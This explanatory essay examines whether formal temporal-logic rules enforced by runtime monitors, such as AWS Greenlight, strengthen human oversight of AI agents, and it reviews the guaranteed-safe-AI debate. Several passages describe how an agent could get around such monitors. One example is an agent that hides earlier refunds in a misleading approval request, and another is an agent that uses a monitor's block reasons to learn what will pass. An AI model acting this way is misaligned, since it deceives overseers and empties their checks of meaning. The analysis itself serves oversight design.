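- **Values have the expected spelling.** A rule that blocks payments to "UK" wouldn't cover "United Kingdom".
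- **The agent uses the named gateway.** The permission check doesn't rule out access through a different one.

Some checks also end without an answer. Dickson says companies can prove mathematically that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is right. He advises them to run new rules in log-only mode first, give each rule a named owner, and keep a person involved in any irreversible action until the rules have proved reliable.

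AWS itself makes bolder claims. Preethi C N, a director at AWS, told Millward (2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*) that the service offers "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent". Matt Garman, the company's chief executive, said small error rates add up over a long task, and put the chance of getting through 1,000 loops with a 0.1% error rate per loop at about 35% (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). The correct figure is about 37%.

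Perfect enforcement wouldn't raise that figure to 100%, because many errors break no rule. An agent that books a flight for the wrong Tuesday may comply with every airline policy. If half of the agent's errors were violations and the gateway turned each one into a correct action, the chance of a run without errors would be 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. The actual chance would be lower, since an agent doesn't always recover after the gateway blocks a call.

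A new tool, or a new value returned by an existing one, can undermine a proof's assumptions even if nobody changes the rule. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, writes that companies will have to test each rule only once, but that would be true only if nothing changed.

### The 99% figure

AWS also advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for an older product with a similar name, the Automated Reasoning checks in Bedrock Guardrails. These check text, such as an answer to a customer, against a policy written in formal logic. They could flag a message that wrongly promises a refund, but they don't control the tool call that issues the refund.

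The figure is AWS's own, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* limits it to "unambiguous translations from natural language to formal logic". If 80 of 100 answers have an unambiguous translation, the figure applies only to those 80. It also doesn't measure the share of a company's rules that AWS's tools translate correctly.

In June 2026 AWS added a tool for repairing these policies. Customers supply test cases, and when one fails, the tool looks for the cause and proposes a change to the logic. A person has to approve the change. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) states that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

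## Do formal specifications make human oversight of agents stronger?

Human oversight of an agent means that people can decide what it may do, find out what it did, and correct it. Mzekandaba reports that most organisations do this by having a person check each step. That gets harder as agents do more. Coding agents can propose thousands of code changes a week, and reviewers struggle to keep up, according to AI Engineer's summary of a 2026 talk by Varun Pant, who leads formal verification teams at AWS. Shashi Bellamkonda of the research firm Infotech told CBINEWS that people who approve actions one by one eventually miss things.

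With a formula, people review the rule instead of every action. A bank with 20 rules and 10,000 sessions a month has 20 formulas to review, plus whatever the monitor reports. The argument that this strengthens oversight has four premises:

1. People can review a formula before the agent acts, and it stays the same until somebody changes it.
2. A monitor gives the same verdict whenever the same events occur.
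3. The monitor is outside the agent, so the agent can't argue with it or switch it off.
4. People can trace each verdict to a rule and to the events that triggered it.

If all of these are true, people can decide in advance what the agent may do, rely on the monitor to apply that decision, and find the cause of any verdict they dislike.

### Reviewing the rule in advance

Someone who approves G(r → O a) in advance approves every verdict the monitor will give, as long as *r* and *a* track the right events. People can also review the company's English sentence in advance, but a model will later decide what the sentence requires in each case.

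Reviewing a formula helps only if the reviewer understands it. The studies of students, researchers and the general public showed that people often misread temporal logic and lean towards approval. Adding a second reviewer may not help much, because both may make the same mistake. If two people each miss a wrong formula 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, both miss it only 9% of the time. But if both read U (until) as W (weak until), the second reviewer will miss the same error as the first.

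Human review also becomes harder as the number of rules grows. Pogorelec reports that LoanLogics, which sells mortgage audit technology, wants to use AWS Greenlight to check that its agents follow the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. If it took 15 minutes to review each policy's formula carefully, 3,000 policies would take 750 hours, and many reviewers would start approving formulas they had barely read.

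Reviewers can check a formula by judging example sessions instead of reading the notation, and they need to do it once per rule rather than once per action. A later reviewer can also check a wrong formula, whereas a hurried approval of a payment can't be taken back once the money has gone. This defence of formulas works well for rules that people test on examples, but poorly for rules they sign off without testing.

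Writing the formula can also be useful before anyone enforces it. Bellamkonda notes that security, legal, communications and finance staff all have to agree on a rule before it can be precise enough to run. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise some of the company's code and got 16 sets of bug fixes. They say such results come about because formalisation makes people and models reason explicitly about their assumptions.

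### Same events, same verdict

An LLM judge would also give the same verdict on the same input if the company froze the model and removed all randomness. But no two sessions are identical, so an overseer needs to know that irrelevant differences won't change the verdict. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis et al., 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, raises this problem for systems that label claims true or false. Such systems usually don't indicate whether the same claim, reworded, would get the same label. In the refund rule, neither *r* nor *a* depends on the customer's tone, so the tone can't affect the verdict.

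Predictable verdicts also help anyone who wants to get around the rule. The refund rule is meant to make a second person consider whether to pay out a large sum. An agent could ask for approval of "a routine billing correction" and leave out that the customer has already had two refunds. The supervisor approves, the agent pays, and the trace satisfies G(r → O a), but nobody has properly considered the payment.

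When a monitor includes a reason for blocking a call, it also shows the agent what kind of call would pass. An agent under pressure to finish will probably try one, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. An employee who understood the rule's purpose might stop instead.

A company can close each loophole as it finds it, for example by applying the $500 limit to the total refunded on a charge. But what the new formula literally requires may also differ from what the company intended.

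Listing what the agent may do, rather than what it may not, leaves less room for evasion. Steve Omohundro, a researcher who advocates provably safe AI, makes this point about DNA synthesis machines in the discussion under Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Under Omohundro's proposal, a biosafety board would list the safe sequences and the machine would make only those, rather than relying on a formula to recognise dangerous DNA. Greenlight similarly blocks tools and network destinations unless the company has allowed them.

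An allowlist would stop the agent from paying through a tool nobody had considered. But it wouldn't stop the misleading request for approval, which uses only permitted tools. It would also block useful actions nobody had thought to list.

Leaving the rule in words doesn't guarantee that the agent will respect its purpose either, as Claude's workaround for the airline's ticket rules showed.

### A checkpoint outside the agent

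Bellamkonda points out that if a misleading instruction leads the agent to try something forbidden, a checkpoint outside the agent can still stop it. Google's LLM judge also runs outside the agent and can do the same, so this premise supports external checks in general, not formulas in particular. Unlike an LLM judge, a formula cannot be swayed by persuasive text, unless one of its propositions depends on a language model or a classifier.

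A checkpoint monitors only the events that pass through it, and many harms are hard to define in terms of those events. A commenter on Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that a programmer could prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but couldn't even state, let alone prove, that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of ordinary requests. The specification would have to cover every way the program might harm the rest of the world. Similarly, each email from a customer service agent could be acceptable while the whole series amounted to harassment.

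Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025) makes a more general argument. Galois, a company that specialises in formal verification, says engineers know how to verify a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run. Verifying a web browser is another matter, because nobody can say precisely what a correct browser is. Outside a few domains, Galois has reason to think that no precise and coherent specification can be written. The most useful specifications tend to have five characteristics, which the refund rule mostly shares:

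| Characteristic | "Large refunds require approval" | "Use good judgement with upset customers" |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mathematics | yes | no |
| Easy to reason about | yes | no |
| Clear boundary between the system and its surroundings | yes, the tool call | no |
| Broad agreement on what it means | once the company settles the details | unlikely |
| Stable when the system changes | yes, if somebody updates the grounding | the words are stable, but not their application |

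An analyst quoted by CBINEWS adds that many companies' policies are in folders, in the heads of a few long-serving employees, or in unwritten exceptions.

A formula can help prevent a harm without defining it. A company that can't define a humiliating email could still require a person to read any email before the agent sends it to more than 100 customers. This rule would miss a humiliating email to 99 people and delay many harmless ones, but it would limit the damage from a mistake. Wayne (2026), who teaches and promotes a temporal specification language, stresses in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that engineers need a property before they can verify it. The company has to choose that property, and it may choose one that is easy to check rather than one that matters.

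### Tracing a verdict to its reasons

The fact-checking survey uses *warrant* to mean a statement, separate from the verdict, of what a system guaranteed and on what grounds. Another program or person must be able to check it. According to the survey, a system's confident mistakes look exactly like its correct answers without warrants.

In the bank's morning session, the gateway denied a $900 refund on charge 23 at 10:40 because the approval was more than 30 minutes old. A formula and an LLM judge would give an overseer different information about such a denial:

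| Question | Formula | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| What settled the verdict? | The latest approval for charge 23 came back at 10:05. | The judge gives an explanation, but the verdict may not follow from it. |
| What would have changed it? | An approval for charge 23 at 10:10 or later | The overseer has to rerun the judge to find out. |
| Would different wording have changed it? | Different wording in the conversation would not. Different wording in the rule might have led to a different formula. | Possibly, in either case |

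Anyone with the log can recompute the formula's results. LoanLogics wants Greenlight partly for this kind of audit trail because, as one of its executives told Pogorelec, "knowing a loan passed isn't enough" in mortgage lending.

This precision can give people more confidence than the translation deserves. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, told an audience that mathematical logic proves "there is no chance of misinterpretation", according to Mzekandaba. That may be true of the step from a formula to a verdict, but a sentence can still be misinterpreted when it is translated into a formula, and Greenlight uses a language model to draft its rules. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification.

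If the refund rule were mistranslated as G(r → F a), the warrants would look just as rigorous. A manager who read "verified" on every report might stop sampling sessions, which was the company's most likely way to discover the mistake. The company could then have less control than when it distrusted its agent.

Ammann argues that every strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the real world that could be wrong, and that formal approaches at least make these assumptions explicit. But explicit assumptions protect people only if those people see them. A company could attach to each verdict the original sentence, the name of the person who approved its translation, and the examples the translation passed. Its reports could also say "complies with formula 12" instead of "verified".

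### Adding an LLM judge

An LLM judge could detect that the request for approval is misleading, or that twenty permitted emails amount to harassment. However, its verdicts vary, and it may make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both run on similar models.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 violations. A judge that misses 5% of violations, whatever their cause, lets 5 through. If half of the attempts come from a misreading of the rule that the judge shares, it lets through those 50 and two or three of the others. A formula can contain the same misreading if a similar model translated the rule, but people can test the formula before it is used.

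AWS's *Prove it part 2* recommends dividing the work so that a language model handles the conversation and automated reasoning checks the logic. When a company combines a judge with a formula, much depends on which can overrule the other:

| Arrangement | What remains guaranteed | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can block calls that the formula allows. | No call that violates the formula gets through. | More harmless work blocked |
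| The judge can allow calls that the formula blocks. | Nothing, because a mistaken judge can let a violation through. | More violations |
| The formula requires the judge's approval before certain calls. | The judge reviews each of those calls first. | Delay, and the judge may be wrong |

The last arrangement is itself a temporal constraint. If x(m) means that the agent sends message *m* to more than 100 customers, and k(m) means that the judge has cleared that message, the rule is

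**∀m G(x(m) → O k(m))**

The formula specifies when a review must happen, and the judge assesses what no formula can describe. A person could replace the judge for the most serious actions.

When the judge can only add denials, each check can catch violations that the other misses. If the formulas catch 75% of violations and the judge catches 60% of the rest, together they catch 90%. If the formulas wrongly block 1% of harmless sessions and the judge independently wrongly blocks 3%, together they block about 4% of harmless sessions. The 60% has to be measured on violations that the formulas miss, because a judge that catches only the same violations as the formulas adds delay without improving detection.

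Overseers can also focus on cases where the formula and the judge disagree, instead of sampling sessions at random. The formula may be too weak if it allows a call that the judge would block, or too strong if it blocks a call that the judge rates as harmless.

### Repeated errors and fixed errors

If errors are independent, an agent with Garman's 0.1% chance of error at each step will make at least one error in about 63% of 1,000-step runs.

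A wrong formula fails differently. Suppose it has a single gap, and call a run "bad" if the agent does something in it that the rule forbids but the formula allows. Let *g* be the share of runs that are bad while the gap is open, and *d* the chance that somebody notices a bad run and corrects the formula before the next one. The gap is still open at run *k* if nobody noticed it in the previous k − 1 runs, which has probability (1 − g·d)^(k−1). Multiplying by *g* and adding up over *N* runs gives the expected number of bad runs:

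**(1 − (1 − g·d)^N) / d**

As *N* grows, this approaches 1/d. If people notice one bad run in ten, the company can expect about ten before it corrects the formula, however often runs reach the gap. These are the results for 10,000 runs:

| Runs that reach the gap (*g*) | Chance of noticing a bad run (*d*) | Expected bad runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 95 |
| 1% | 0 | 100 |
| 100% | 10% | 10 |
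| 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 10,000 |

The formula does far better than the 6,300 runs with errors in every row except the last. The last row describes a gap that every run reaches and nobody notices, which could happen if, for example, fraudsters have found it and the company no longer checks its sessions.

The comparison favours the formula in some ways. Garman's error rate is illustrative, and many of the errors would be harmless or break no rule. An agent that made one error per million steps would make errors in only about 10 of the 10,000 runs, matching the formula's best result in the table. Real errors also cluster in particular runs, and agents sometimes notice and repair them. A policy with 20 separate gaps could have 20 times as many bad runs as a policy with one, and a hasty correction can open a new gap.

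In another way, the comparison understates the formula's value. A gap in the monitor doesn't make the agent break the rule. If the company also keeps the rule in the agent's instructions, a violation gets past the monitor only when the agent disregards those instructions in a case where the formula is wrong, which keeps *g* low. The company loses this protection if it drops the written rule because it trusts the monitor.

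The result therefore depends mostly on whether people notice violations, and a monitor with a weak formula won't report the ones it lets through. People have to find those through complaints, audits, sampled sessions or a judge that disagrees with the monitor. Correcting the formula protects later runs, but it doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

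Researchers have had a similar argument about much more powerful systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a family of approaches that would give such systems, including ones that act in the physical world, quantitative safety guarantees. A safety specification describes what is acceptable, a world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, and a verifier checks the predictions against the specification. For the refund agent, the specification is the formula, the world model describes what the tools do, and a model checker could be the verifier.

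Andrew Dickson objects that such proofs "will not be guarantees about the world itself", only about simplified representations of it. Engineers verified the software on the Perseverance Mars lander, but their proof didn't cover the landing or a short circuit in the computer. Similarly, a proof that an approval comes before every refund doesn't show that the supervisor read the request.

Ammann replies that a world model doesn't have to be exact, provided it includes everything the real system might do, and possibly more. Researchers call such a model a *sound overapproximation*. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. The assumption that an agent may attempt any action at any time is also a sound overapproximation, and it was enough to verify the refund monitor.

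Ammann's reply therefore succeeds for rules about tool calls, but it is less convincing for rules about an agent's effects on people. One commenter on the essay asked how anyone would overapproximate human psychology. A cautious model would have to allow for almost any reaction to an email, so engineers could prove very little about the email's effects.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the original proposal, answered Ammann in the same discussion. Hatfield-Dodds thought the approach suits well-understood, closed domains, "excluding e.g. natural language", but objected that its advocates stress the need for guarantees about current and near-future AI, which is much broader. Hatfield-Dodds also called the approach "vaporware" and argued that anyone who believed in the guarantee would have no reason to monitor the system at runtime. This last objection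 is weak because the guarantee depends on assumptions, and a monitor can detect when some of them fail. In Ammann's account, the system then falls back on more conservative behaviour.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

Since then, the advocates have been right that proofs would take less human effort. In the discussion of Andrew Dickson's essay, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. In September 2026, Tolmach and Klaus wrote that AI was doing much of the proof work and that engineers were attempting targets that had been out of reach a few years earlier. Products such as Greenlight now run formal checks on tool calls, though these checks are much narrower than the original proposal.

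Proofs now take less work, but it is no easier to specify what people want. Galois suggested in 2025 that once engineers have a good specification, verification is "not difficult, merely expensive". Tolmach and Klaus now say the bottleneck is specification and modelling. When a rule starts as an English sentence, specification includes translating it into a formula, and a proof about the finished formula cannot show that the translation is correct.

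A researcher who works on guaranteed safe AI argued in the discussion that proofs are valuable partly because they narrow down where an error can be. If every proven part works, the error must be a mismatch between the world and either the model or the specification. The researcher called the approach one imperfect layer of protection among several, and conceded that "guaranteed" is therefore a misleading name.

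Ammann also hopes that formal specifications will open oversight to people outside the company. A society could decide through public debate which risks it accepts, and outsiders could audit the resulting guarantees, whereas companies often keep their system prompts secret. To audit a translated rule, outsiders would need to know the original sentence as well as the formula, and which tool calls make *r* and *a* true.
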